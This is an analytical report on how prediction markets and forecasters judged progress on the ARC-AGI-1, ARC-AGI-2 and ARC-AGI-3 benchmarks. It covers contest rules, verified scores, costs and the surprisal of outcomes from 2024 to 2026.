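In its o3 report, ARC Prize promised to run the grand prize until someone created an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%. It did not specify which version of the benchmark it meant, and in the sentence before, it announced that ARC-AGI-2 would launch alongside the 2025 contest. Under the rules of *ARC Prize 2025*, a program that solved 85% of the ARC-AGI-1 private set that year would not have won a prize.

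Pfau's criteria kept the old private set and the 85% threshold. By May 2025 the market's title included a new label, "v1, 2024 dataset", to distinguish it from the new contest. The market's price fell a lot, though not steadily.

| Date of the copy | Price of YES in Pfau's market |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | 49% |
| 12 March 2025 | 29% |
| 18 May 2025 | 5% |
| 7 June 2025 | 20% |
| 13 September 2025 | 9% |
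| 29 October 2025 | 12% |
| 7 February 2026 | 7% |

Only the first price comes from the market's own page. The others come from lists of related questions on other pages, such as Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* for September, which don't show how many traders each market had. The listed prices can also be out of date. The June list gave a rival market 12%, the same as in March, although the May list had given it 2%. So the apparent recovery to 20% may be an old price. The February 2026 figure is almost certainly old, because the market's deadline had passed and four other prices on that page match the May copy exactly.

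The market had dropped to 29% before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March. Traders had known since December that a new version was coming, so they may have expected the old contest to end. Once it ended, no program could reach 85% on the old private set in a contest.

One trader on Pfau's market had already called a switch to a harder set unfair. The rival market asked whether anyone would claim the grand prize before January 2026, and another trader objected there that a winner now needed 85% on version two. A copy of the Manifold page from 13 September 2025 shows that market at 8% with 78 traders.

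So one market continued to use the old puzzles and the other switched to the new ones, and YES buyers should have lost in both. No copy of Pfau's market showing its final resolution seems to survive, but under its criteria it should clearly have resolved NO, because nobody reported 85% on the old private set by the end of 2025. ARC Prize confirmed that the grand prize was also unclaimed after the 2025 contest.

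Some of the losing traders judged AI progress well. Anyone who bought YES at 49% on 16 December 2024 saw a model pass 85% on hidden ARC puzzles four days later, but could still expect to lose the bet. The traders' collective forecast implied a 51% chance of NO, so that outcome would be about as surprising as the result of a coin toss (about 1 bit of surprisal).

### The later dates in Greenblatt's market

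Greenblatt's market stayed open for results before 2026, 2028 and 2030. Between June and October 2025, the market's probability of a result before 2026 fell from 91% to 82%, while the probabilities for the two later dates stayed at 92% and 95%.

The October copy on Manifold also listed Pfau's market, at 12%. Both markets concerned a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2025, but their prices were 70 points apart. Greenblatt had said that he would normally accept a success in the main contest, so his event could hardly be less likely than Pfau's. The gap roughly measures how much traders thought his looser terms mattered.

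The same list included a market titled "AI solves the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) by 2028", priced at 25%. Going by the title, the price should have been higher than Greenblatt's 82%, because it allowed two more years and mentioned no cost limit. Presumably the market's criteria were much stricter, or its traders had stopped paying attention.

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, seems to have met Greenblatt's terms about three weeks before the first of the remaining deadlines. According to the note that Willison quoted, ARC Prize verified its most expensive version, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per puzzle. At that price, all 400 public puzzles would cost $4,656, less than half the limit.

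ARC Prize measured GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% on semi-private puzzles, but Greenblatt asked about public ones. o3-preview, o1-preview and GPT-4o all scored higher on the public set than on the semi-private set, so GPT-5.2 Pro would very probably have passed 85% on the public set too. Its high semi-private score also makes it hard to exclude the model for overfitting. The option for a result before 2026 should therefore have resolved YES, along with the two later ones, unless Greenblatt insisted on a published public-set score. No surviving copy of the market page seems to show his decision. If he resolved it YES, the surprisal at the October price of 82% was only 0.3 bits.

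### How each question came out

The table gives the outcome of each 2024 question about ARC-AGI-1. Prices marked "Undated" come from the copy of 23 February 2025 and probably date from late 2024, but could be from after o3. Where no final resolution survives, the table gives the outcome that the written criteria imply.

| Question | What had to happen | Forecast before o3 | Outcome | What decided it |
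|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, opened July 2024 | An AI scores 85% | Median 8 July 2026, 4 forecasters | 20 December 2024 | No cost limit in the title |
| Metaculus, opened October 2024 | An AI system scores 85% | No reliable copy | Open in November 2025 | Unclear |
| Greenblatt, before 2025 | 85% on the public set for about $10,000 | No copy | NO | Cost limit |
| Greenblatt, before 2026 | The same | No copy | YES, by its terms | GPT-5.2 Pro was within the limit |
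| Pfau, by the end of 2024 | 85% on the private set | 4%, undated | NO, by its terms | Private set |
| Pfau, by the end of 2025 | The same | 49% on 16 December 2024, 202 traders | NO, by its terms | Private set |
| Grand prize before January 2026 | ARC Prize awards any part of it | 53%, undated | NO, by its terms | Prize moved to ARC-AGI-2 |
| Grand prize won by a language model | A language model is the winner | 41%, undated | Open in December 2025 at 35%, 31 traders | No winner yet |
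| Year of the grand prize | Someone claims it | 58% before 2027, undated, 22 traders | Open after 2025 | No winner yet |
| Good Judgment Open | Score of the 2024 first-prize winner | 1% for 85% or more, 45 forecasters | 40% to just under 55% | Only the contest winner counted |

The Good Judgment Open question closed on 11 November 2024, so o3 could not have affected it. The market on a language model could stay open for years. Its creator said on Manifold that it resolves when ARC Prize awards the grand prize or shuts down the competition, and that an unclaimed prize in 2024 would not necessarily make it resolve NO. Like the other markets on who wins the grand prize and when, it began as a question about ARC-AGI-1 and now depends on harder puzzles.

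### When did AI pass 85%?

ARC-AGI-1 was solved on 20 December 2024 if any cost is allowed, and about a year later if the cost must be modest. OpenAI's released version of o3 scored 53% in the April 2025 retest, and commercial models' scores then gradually rose again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives verified scores of 72.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 86.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is cheaper than GPT-5.2 Pro.

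*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, put the cost of o3-preview's 88% at roughly $4,500 per puzzle, about 390 times the $11.64 that GPT-5.2 Pro later needed for a slightly better score. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice the $5 or so that ARC Prize had paid people, but GPT-5.2 Thinking was probably cheaper than people. OpenAI charged a twelfth as much per token for Thinking as for Pro, so if both used about the same number of tokens, Thinking cost around $1 per puzzle.

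The first affordable score above 85% may predate 11 December, though only by a few weeks. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also includes previews of unreleased models. ARC Prize treats these results as unofficial, and it estimates the cost of one from the price of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025.

Using the affordable date at all makes a bigger difference to how the July 2024 Metaculus forecast is judged. If GPT-5.2 counts as the solution, the median was only seven months too late. If the four forecasters spread their probability evenly between the lower quartile and the median, they gave about a 36% chance to dates up to 11 December 2025, a surprisal of 1.5 bits. They may well have had something like an affordable system in mind, but their question did not require one.

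With only 100 semi-private puzzles, scores just above the threshold are not conclusive. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 86.2% is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 78% to 92%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% with 83% to 95%. Scores in 2026 were high enough to be conclusive. AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026), which collects published scores, listed 87 models in October. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 shared the lead at 98.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 97.5%. A score of 98% implies a long-run rate above about 93%.

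The leading models now score within a puzzle or so of one another, so the benchmark can no longer rank them. They also match the two people who attempted the private set, who scored 97% and 98%. On the strictest reading of "human-level", AI reached that level in 2026, although the people and the models solved different puzzles.

These later scores are weaker evidence of general ability than they appear. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic, and drops in performance that suggest models have memorised public data. Chollet's 2024 objection to systems trained to anticipate the test therefore applied more strongly by 2026 than it had to o3-preview.

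### Has an open system met the original contest limits?

Nobody seems to have reached 85% under the 2024 contest rules, but small systems have improved since the ARChitects won with 53.5%. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The company Poetiq claims more than 40% for less than a cent per puzzle with a system built on GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download from OpenAI. That is far cheaper than the contests allow, but the model's 120 billion parameters do not fit in the memory of the P100, the processor the 2024 rules required.

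The closest result comes from the IT company Cognizant, whose *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. The model reads one example and the new grid, then writes the answer cell by cell. Each cell comes with its row and column to preserve the layout when the grid becomes a sequence. During training, the model learns to predict four cells or markers ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%. To answer a puzzle, it solves rotated, reflected and recoloured versions, undoes those changes in the answers and submits the two that fit best.

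Eight such models together scored about 80% on the public set, roughly 20 puzzles short of the threshold. But the contest used private puzzles, and icecuber's program lost more than half its score between the public and semi-private sets. Speed is also a problem, because training and testing one model took a little over four hours on an H100, a much newer processor than the P100. If the H100 is only ten times as fast at this work, one model would need more than 40 hours on contest hardware, and all eight about two weeks. Cognizant's fast version would finish in about three hours, but it scores 44%.

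The lack of a winner does not show that 85% is out of reach on that hardware. The contest lasted five months, and since March 2025 there has been no prize for beating the old private set. ARC Prize's 2026 contests use ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

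## How did forecasts about ARC-AGI-2 fare?

In his December 2024 report on o3 for ARC Prize, three months before ARC-AGI-2 was released, Chollet wrote that o3 might score under 30% on the new benchmark even with heavy compute. He expected that a smart person would still score over 95% without training. ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, and it scored 3%.

The forecast about o3 was correct by a wide margin, but it was fairly safe because Chollet already had early test results and his team was designing the puzzles to be hard for AI. The 3% score also came from the weaker model that OpenAI released in April, so it doesn't test the forecast's claim about heavy compute.

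It was much harder to predict how long the benchmark would last. In the same report, ARC Prize wrote about designing "enduring" benchmarks with OpenAI and others, but gave no date. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6% by February 2026, eleven months after the release, and 92.5% by July, but the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Forecasters who expected low scores were therefore right if they meant contest entries but wrong if they meant the best systems overall, as some did.

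### What ARC Prize made harder

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the original's grids, hidden rules and two guesses. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* lists three main changes. ARC Prize removed the puzzles that a brute-force search could solve. It calibrated the puzzles' difficulty by testing them on people. Most puzzles now also combine two or more rules. For example, a puzzle might require the solver to recolour each shape according to its size and then move only the shapes that touch an edge, with no credit for finding just one of the rules.

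ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation puzzles and 240 hidden ones, which are split between a semi-private set and a private set. According to a trader on Manifold, ARC Prize corrected mistakes in eight of the public puzzles within days of the release.

Systems that people ran on both versions give the clearest measure of how much harder ARC-AGI-2 is than ARC-AGI-1. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes Berman's 2025 program, which is much like his 2024 one but writes its candidate rules in plain English instead of Python. It scored 50 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and Cognizant's small model scored almost 60 points lower.

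| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released o3 | 53% | 3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's small model | 76% | 17% |
| Berman's 2025 program | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The Tiny Recursive Model scored below o3 on ARC-AGI-1 but above it on ARC-AGI-2. This shows that a score on the first benchmark was a poor guide to the score on the second, which made forecasting harder. It doesn't mean that the Tiny Recursive Model reasons better than o3, since its creator built and trained it for puzzles of this kind.

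### Does "human level" mean 60% or 100%?

ARC Prize tested about 400 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. According to Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2, each person received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and the average tester got about 60% right.

ARC Prize nevertheless gives the human score as 100%, because each puzzle was solved by at least two people. This is a panel's score, and no single tester needs to have come close to it. If ten people each had an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it 99.8% of the time. A comparable score for AI would pool the answers of many models and count every puzzle that any two of them solved. A single model that scored 100% would therefore be far above the average tester.

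The 60% may understate what people can do when they try hard, since the testers had limited time and could give up on a puzzle. One trader on Manifold tried several public puzzles and solved more than 90% of them, each within five minutes and two attempts. That is close to Chollet's figure of 95% for a smart person, but the trader chose which puzzles to try, and nobody seems to have tested Chollet's figure properly.

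The date at which AI reached human level depends on the baseline. The best score passed 60% between December 2025 and February 2026. By July it had passed the 85% that the contest requires, but not 95% or 100%.

### Would the new benchmark stay hard?

Traders on Manifold bet on whether ARC Prize would succeed in making a benchmark that was easy for people and hard for AI. The market would resolve YES if the best AI score in the three months after the announcement was less than half the human level. The market's creator set the human level at 60%, the average TechCrunch had reported, so every AI system had to stay below 30% until late June 2025. Systems could use any amount of compute. In a copy of the market page dated 14 April 2025, the probability of YES was 82%, with 28 traders.

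They were right. Berman's 29.4% was a record when he announced it later that year, and the previous best was 25%, so no system could have reached 30% by June. A price of 82% gives a surprisal of 0.3 bits and a Brier score of 0.03.

The price should then have risen to nearly 100%, because a later benchmark could not have turned the result into a NO. But it was only 88% in Manifold's copy of 14 September. One more person had traded in those five months, and the total amount traded had grown by Ṁ550. The traders had probably stopped paying attention, so the remaining 12% is not evidence of doubt.

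Three months was also a short test. Bayesian, one of the traders, pointed this out in the spring and thought AI might reach 50% by the end of the year. That was the better forecast of how long the puzzles would last, though Bayesian's only indication of confidence was "idk".

### The winning score in the 2025 contest

The contest ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025 and drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before. ARC Prize (2025) announced in December that NVARC had won with 24.03% on the private set, at $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024 with 53.5% on the old puzzles, had substantially improved their system but scored 16.53% and came second.

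NVARC consisted of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. According to NVIDIA, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model. They used artificial puzzles and further training on each new puzzle, much as the 2024 winners had. They also added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) collected forecasts of the winning score from 17 people between July and November. Manifold had a similar market with 29 traders. The stored copy of that market is dated 7 February 2026, but it shows the market still open. It also lists Pfau's market at 9%, its price in September 2025, so the prices below probably date from around then.

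| Winning score | Good Judgment Open, final forecast | Manifold, probably about September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15% | 4% |
| 20% to just under 30% | 54% | 23% |
| 30% or higher | 32% | 73% |

The Good Judgment Open crowd gave roughly a 54% chance to the outcome that NVARC's score of 24% produced. Manifold traders gave it roughly 23%, and the average score they expected was 41.5%. This doesn't show that the smaller Good Judgment Open crowd was better at forecasting, because its forecast dates from the contest's close, when people could see the scores on the Kaggle leaderboard, and the Manifold prices may be two months older.

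Manifold's prices were also inconsistent. The options in the top-score market implied a 25% chance that the winning score would be 50% or more, while a separate market on the same event stood at 16%. The winning score was below 50%, so traders were too optimistic in both markets, though 16% was not a large error.

The writers of the Good Judgment Open question had apparently learned from 2024, when forecasters had expected the ineligible MindsAI to win. They now stated that the score of a disqualified entry would not count. (MindsAI published its code this time and took third place with 12.64%.)

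But a companion question, Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), suggests that many people still misunderstood the contest. Its 23 forecasters gave OpenAI a 29% chance of having the best model, Google 17%, and Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta 27% together. They gave the correct answer, "Another organization", 28%, for a surprisal of 1.8 bits.

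OpenAI's and Google's leading models could not enter the offline contest. A company could have entered a smaller model that ran offline, as NVIDIA's researchers did, but forecasters probably didn't give such entries more than a 70% chance. The question may have encouraged the mistake by sending readers to ARC Prize's leaderboard, which also ranks commercial models.

If forecasters had commercial models in mind, some may have been right about the score for the wrong reason. Berman's 29.4% seems to have been the best score by any system when the question closed, and NVARC's 24% was also between 20% and 30%. Someone who misread the rules would therefore have chosen the same answer as someone who understood them.

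### Betting on models that could not enter

The clearest example of the confusion is a trader who bought YES on a contest market in the summer of 2025, after xAI's Grok 4 set a new record on ARC-AGI-2. The trader reasoned that once models score above 10% on a hard benchmark, they usually solve it sooner than people expect. But the price had not moved when Grok 4's score came out, so the trader became suspicious and read the rules, which excluded Grok 4 and any commercial model that might beat it. The trader sold the shares and looked for a market on the best score by any system, but found none.

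The reasoning about AI was good, and the best model scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within about a year, but the forecast question was about small offline programs.

The same misunderstanding appears in the comments on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*. This is apparently the market on which a sceptic had offered Ṁ5,000 at even odds, under a new and clearer title. The trader bens had bet on NO thinking that any system could count, then asked whether the market covered only open-source entries that used $50 of compute. Bayesian confirmed that it did. Bens did not mind having been wrong, because the stricter reading made NO more likely.

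The trader Bayesian later recalled that a linked market had risen above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, adding, "Then gpt5 underperformed and i got owned". Another trader had asked what commercial language models had to do with the market. In December, someone was still asking whether the contest might reopen for GPT-5.2.

The market, which had 78 traders, resolved NO on 5 December, so the sceptic who had offered even odds was on the winning side. The sceptic would have lost a bet that allowed any system at any cost, because Poetiq had announced a score above 50% on 20 November and ARC Prize verified a score of 54%.

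### How fast did frontier models improve?

The best verified score rose from 3% in spring 2025 to 25%, and Berman's program then raised it to 29.4%. The largest gains of the year came in November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% and its slower version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% that month.

Poetiq then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model. ARC Prize calls the method a refinement loop, and it resembles the repeated checking and revising that Greenblatt and Berman used with earlier models in 2024. But Poetiq used a much stronger model, so it started from 31%, while Greenblatt had started from 9% on easier puzzles.

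If scores had kept rising at their average rate from mid-April 2025 (3%) to early December (54%), they would have reached 85% in late April 2026. The best score was 84.6% in February, about two months earlier. On 120 puzzles, that score is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 77% to 90%, so it doesn't show whether the best system was above 85%. July's 92.5% is compatible with about 86% to 96%, which is good evidence that the best system was above 85% by then.

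Very few market prices can be compared with these scores, because most traders were betting on the contest. Struct lists a real-money market on an 85% score in 2025. That market should have resolved to NO whichever systems it covered, because the best contest entry and the best commercial system both fell more than 30 points short.

ARC Prize made a prediction in December 2025 when it wrote that closing the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly a matter of engineering, while closing the gap in efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The claim about accuracy held up well, as the best score rose by 30 points in about ten weeks. The claim was also a marked change of tone from 2024, when ARC Prize offered a million dollars on the premise that progress needed new ideas, although ARC Prize itself counted reasoning models as such an idea.

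ARC Prize also gave a reason to discount the high scores. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff found that the model called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize believed that models were now overfitting to both versions of the benchmark, because the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones that training on the public ones helps. It could not tell whether companies were doing this on purpose or how much it raised the scores.

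A model can't solve a puzzle with an unfamiliar pair of rules just by knowing the colour codes, so memorisation alone is a poor explanation for the 92.5% score. But familiarity with the format and the kinds of rules Chollet's team likes to use probably helps, and the human testers had no such practice. Once a benchmark becomes famous, companies have a reason to work on it and plenty of public material to train on, which should shorten forecasts of how long it will last.

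### Why has the grand prize lagged so far behind?

To win the grand prize in 2025, an entrant had to score 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, run its system offline within a compute limit, and publish its code. Each of these conditions excluded some systems that scored well.

According to the ARC Prize leaderboard, contest entries can cost at most $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. Commercial models could cost up to $10,000 to run and still appear on the leaderboard. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

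| System, late 2025 | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost relative to the contest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 | 0.5 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | 2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | 5 times |
| Poetiq's program with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | 73 times |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | 185 times |

The compute limit clearly excludes the two most expensive systems. It matters less for Gemini 3 Pro, which beat NVARC by seven points at only twice the limit, a price that includes Google's profit. NVARC used less than half the money available to it. So at the end of 2025, the offline rule was probably a bigger obstacle than the compute limit. If contestants could have called Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, a modest fall in its price would have let any of them score 31%. But no model available in 2025 would have brought them to 85% at any price.

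The offline rule means that contestants need a model they can download and run on Kaggle's hardware. To match a large closed model, they have to wait for someone to release a small open one with the same abilities, or build it themselves. At the end of 2024, the best contest entry trailed the best system of any kind by 32 points, counting o3-preview's expensive run. A year later, when both groups had moved to harder puzzles, it still trailed by 30 points.

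ARC Prize's open-source rule gives a company with a valuable method little reason to enter, as it did in 2024. Under the 2026 rules, contestants must release their own code and methods, with almost no restrictions on use, before they receive their official private scores. Third-party software only needs an ordinary open-source licence.

Traders were slow to give up on the prize. Manifold's market on whether it would be claimed before January 2026 still stood at 9% on 24 November 2025, three weeks after the contest had closed with no entry near the required 85%.

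### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize opened a new ARC-AGI-2 contest on 25 March 2026, alongside one on ARC-AGI-3. Submissions are due on 2 November and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December, so the outcome is still unknown as of early October.

AlexNot, an entry by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, shows some progress under contest conditions. It uses no neural network and searches for the simplest set of rules that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It needs about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, or $0.000035 per puzzle. On its own, it solves 13.33% of the public puzzles. It leaves most of the allotted time unused, so Case and Danger could also run NVARC's winning program from 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

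AlexNot's 31.53% is seven points above NVARC's winning score, but the leaderboard and the final ranking may use different puzzles, so the gap may not be entirely due to AlexNot. Other teams may also have scored higher. Still, 31.53% is more than 50 points short of 85%, and a commercial model has already scored above 90%.

Against that background, the probability in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* looks strangely high. In a copy of the page dated 17 June 2026, it was 45%, with 83 traders, up from about 30%, probably in September 2025. Around the end of April, an automated account had bet on NO and put the chance at about 12%, citing NVARC's 24% and a best commercial score of about 77%. The commercial figure was too low, because a system had already reached 84.6% in February.

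The market's wording may explain part of the difference. Its main rule requires a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. But if the test or the threshold changes, another clause instead requires a payout of "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize", or a binding commitment to pay it.

In 2026, ARC Prize changed what "grand prize" means for ARC-AGI-2, and a team can now win it without scoring near 85%. Under the current rules, the $275,000 grand prize goes to the team with the best written account of its solution, which judges grade on six criteria. A score of 85% earns a separate $150,000 bonus, which ARC Prize intends to carry over to 2027 if nobody wins it. A draft on ARC Prize's website six days before the launch had instead described 2026 as the benchmark's last year on Kaggle and awarded the grand prize to the top score, which could also have been far below 85%.

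Either resolution is defensible, and the market's creator will have to choose. The main rule still requires 85%, and the market refers to a $1 million prize that no longer exists in that form, which both favor NO. But the clause on changes favors YES, and it seems to have been written for this situation.

Suppose a contest entry has a 12% chance of reaching 85%. A price of 45% would then make sense if traders saw about a 38% chance that the market would pay out even if no entry reached 85%. The surviving comments don't show that traders reasoned this way. Some may have seen commercial models approaching 85% and forgotten, as others did in 2025, that those models can't enter.

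## How did forecasts about ARC-AGI-3 fare?

Forecasters again expected AI to take longer than it did, though the main market was only a few months late. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when the best model scored about 0.5%. In June, traders on Manifold put the median date for a score of 50% in late December. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

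### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to learn what each control does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

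The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes how the organisers chose the games. Their threshold was that random button presses should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they tolerated lucky wins on opening levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers kept it only if at least two finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that people solve 100% of the games refers to this test, so the figure describes a panel rather than a typical person, as it did for ARC-AGI-2.

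Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and 55 private games for the contest. It made both hidden sets harder than the public games and different from them, to prevent the overfitting it suspected on the earlier versions.

### Why scores stay low and then jump

ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the AI gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

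Squaring makes early progress look small. An AI that goes from using ten times as many actions as the human to five times as many gains 3 points on a level. Halving its actions again gains 12 points, and halving them once more gains 48. The level weights add to this effect. In the invented example below, an AI completes one more level at each step and also becomes more efficient.

| Levels completed, out of five | Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the game |
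|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times as many | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 times | 5% |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 18% |
| 4 | 1.25 times | 43% |
| 5 | 1.1 times | 83% |

In practice the low end is even flatter, because ARC Prize stops a run once it has used five times as many actions as the human did on a level. In ARC Prize's own example, the human takes 10 actions and the AI takes 100. On the official leaderboard, that run would end after 50 actions and the level would score zero.

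In March 2026, the X user scaling01 predicted that scores would be uninformative for most of the year and then climb quickly from about 20% to 80%. *momom2's Shortform* also argued that the score is most informative only near human performance.

scaling01 also tried to estimate what an ordinary person would score. Suppose the median player completes 60% of the levels and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline. The score is then 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, instead put people reliably above 90%. With estimates this far apart, "human level" is at least as slippery here as it was for the earlier versions.

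### A change of rules in April

The original baseline was the second-best result among the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and no level could score above 100%. One Manifold trader finished a game in 469 actions, against a baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because they took more actions than the baseline on a couple of levels and earned nothing extra for taking fewer on the others.

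In April, alongside ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers changed the scoring rules. The baseline became roughly the median of the players who completed the level. A level can now score up to 115%, so a fast level can make up for a slow one, but a game still can't score more than 100%.

ARC Prize put the net effect of the more generous rules at about half a percentage point, but the launch scores changed by less. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.37% to 0.40%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20% despite the change. None of these differences mean much. If every game had five levels, finishing the first level of one game at human efficiency would add 0.12 percentage points, so Opus 4.6's new score would equal finishing about four first levels.

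### From 0.5% to 62.7% in five months

The table shows how the best score on the semi-private games rose. The last column gives the square root of each score, to undo the squaring. That root is roughly how efficient a model would have to be, compared with people, to get that score by completing every level.

| Date | Model | Score | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 7% |
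| By early July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 12% |
| By 10 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 28% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 55% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard conditions | 62.7% | 79% |

scaling01 was right about the shape of the curve. Scores stayed close to zero until July and then rose by 55 points in about eight weeks. The climb began earlier than "most of 2026" suggests, and under standard conditions no model had reached 80% by September. The square roots also rise much faster in the summer than in the spring, so squaring made the jump look bigger but did not create it.

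Alberto wrote on 10 July that if you extended the line on the chart "the way the AI guys like to do", the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. He was partly making fun of the method, but it worked well. GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored about 18 times as much as GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% three months earlier.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined what was holding the spring models back by comparing their recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each public game. In the most common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did, for instance that a key rotated an object, but misunderstood the game as a whole. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Forecasters could have learned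 from the spring analysis what the models lacked, but not that a model would have it by September.

### When would a model reach 50%?

Echo Nolan opened the Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* before the April rule change. It accepts only scores on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. Nolan was annoyed that the rules had changed after people had traded, but adopted the new ones because ARC Prize doesn't publish the hidden-game results needed to calculate scores under the old rules.

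A copy dated 17 June 2026 shows 26 traders, about Ṁ1,500 in trades and these probabilities:

| 50% reached before | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 15% |
| 1 January 2027 | 52% |
| 1 July 2027 | 81% |
| 1 January 2028 | 87% |
| 1 January 2029 | 91% |

If the traders spread their probability evenly between July and January, they gave about a 28% chance to dates up to 3 September, when ARC Prize published Astra's score. That was about three and a half months before their median date, around 22 December, but within the middle half of their forecast, which began around 20 August.

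The 15% for July looks out of date. On 17 June the best score was 1.5% at most, and hardly anyone can have thought it had a 15% chance of reaching 50% in two weeks. Replacing the 15% with 1% and leaving the 52% unchanged puts Astra's date near the 19th percentile and raises the surprisal from 1.8 bits to 2.4. Either way, the surprise was about as large as the two or three bits for o3. With so little money in the market, one trader could have moved any of these prices, so the similarity may be partly luck.

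No copy of the page from after 3 September seems to survive. By the market's terms, the options for 2027 and later should resolve YES and the July 2026 option NO. A trader could object that Astra's 62.7% cost $26,098, because a note in a July copy of ARC Prize's leaderboard limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. But ARC Prize's report shows Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, so the note is probably left over from the earlier benchmarks.

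A companion Manifold market, *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, had 22 traders in a copy dated 1 May and gave OpenAI a 32% chance, Anthropic 26%, Google 23% and anyone else 18%. OpenAI won, and its 32% was not far above the 25% that a blind guess among the four options would have given it.

### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model can remember between moves. At launch, ARC Prize described its official test as having no harness. The test gave each model a three-sentence explanation of how to reply and told it to win. Only the model's last reply carried over to the next turn, so the model lost anything it had worked out in its hidden reasoning but hadn't written in that reply.

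Chollet defended this on X. According to The Decoder, he argued that ordinary people can handle a new game without special guidance, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. He worried that a harness could contain its designer's intelligence, which would then be credited to the model.

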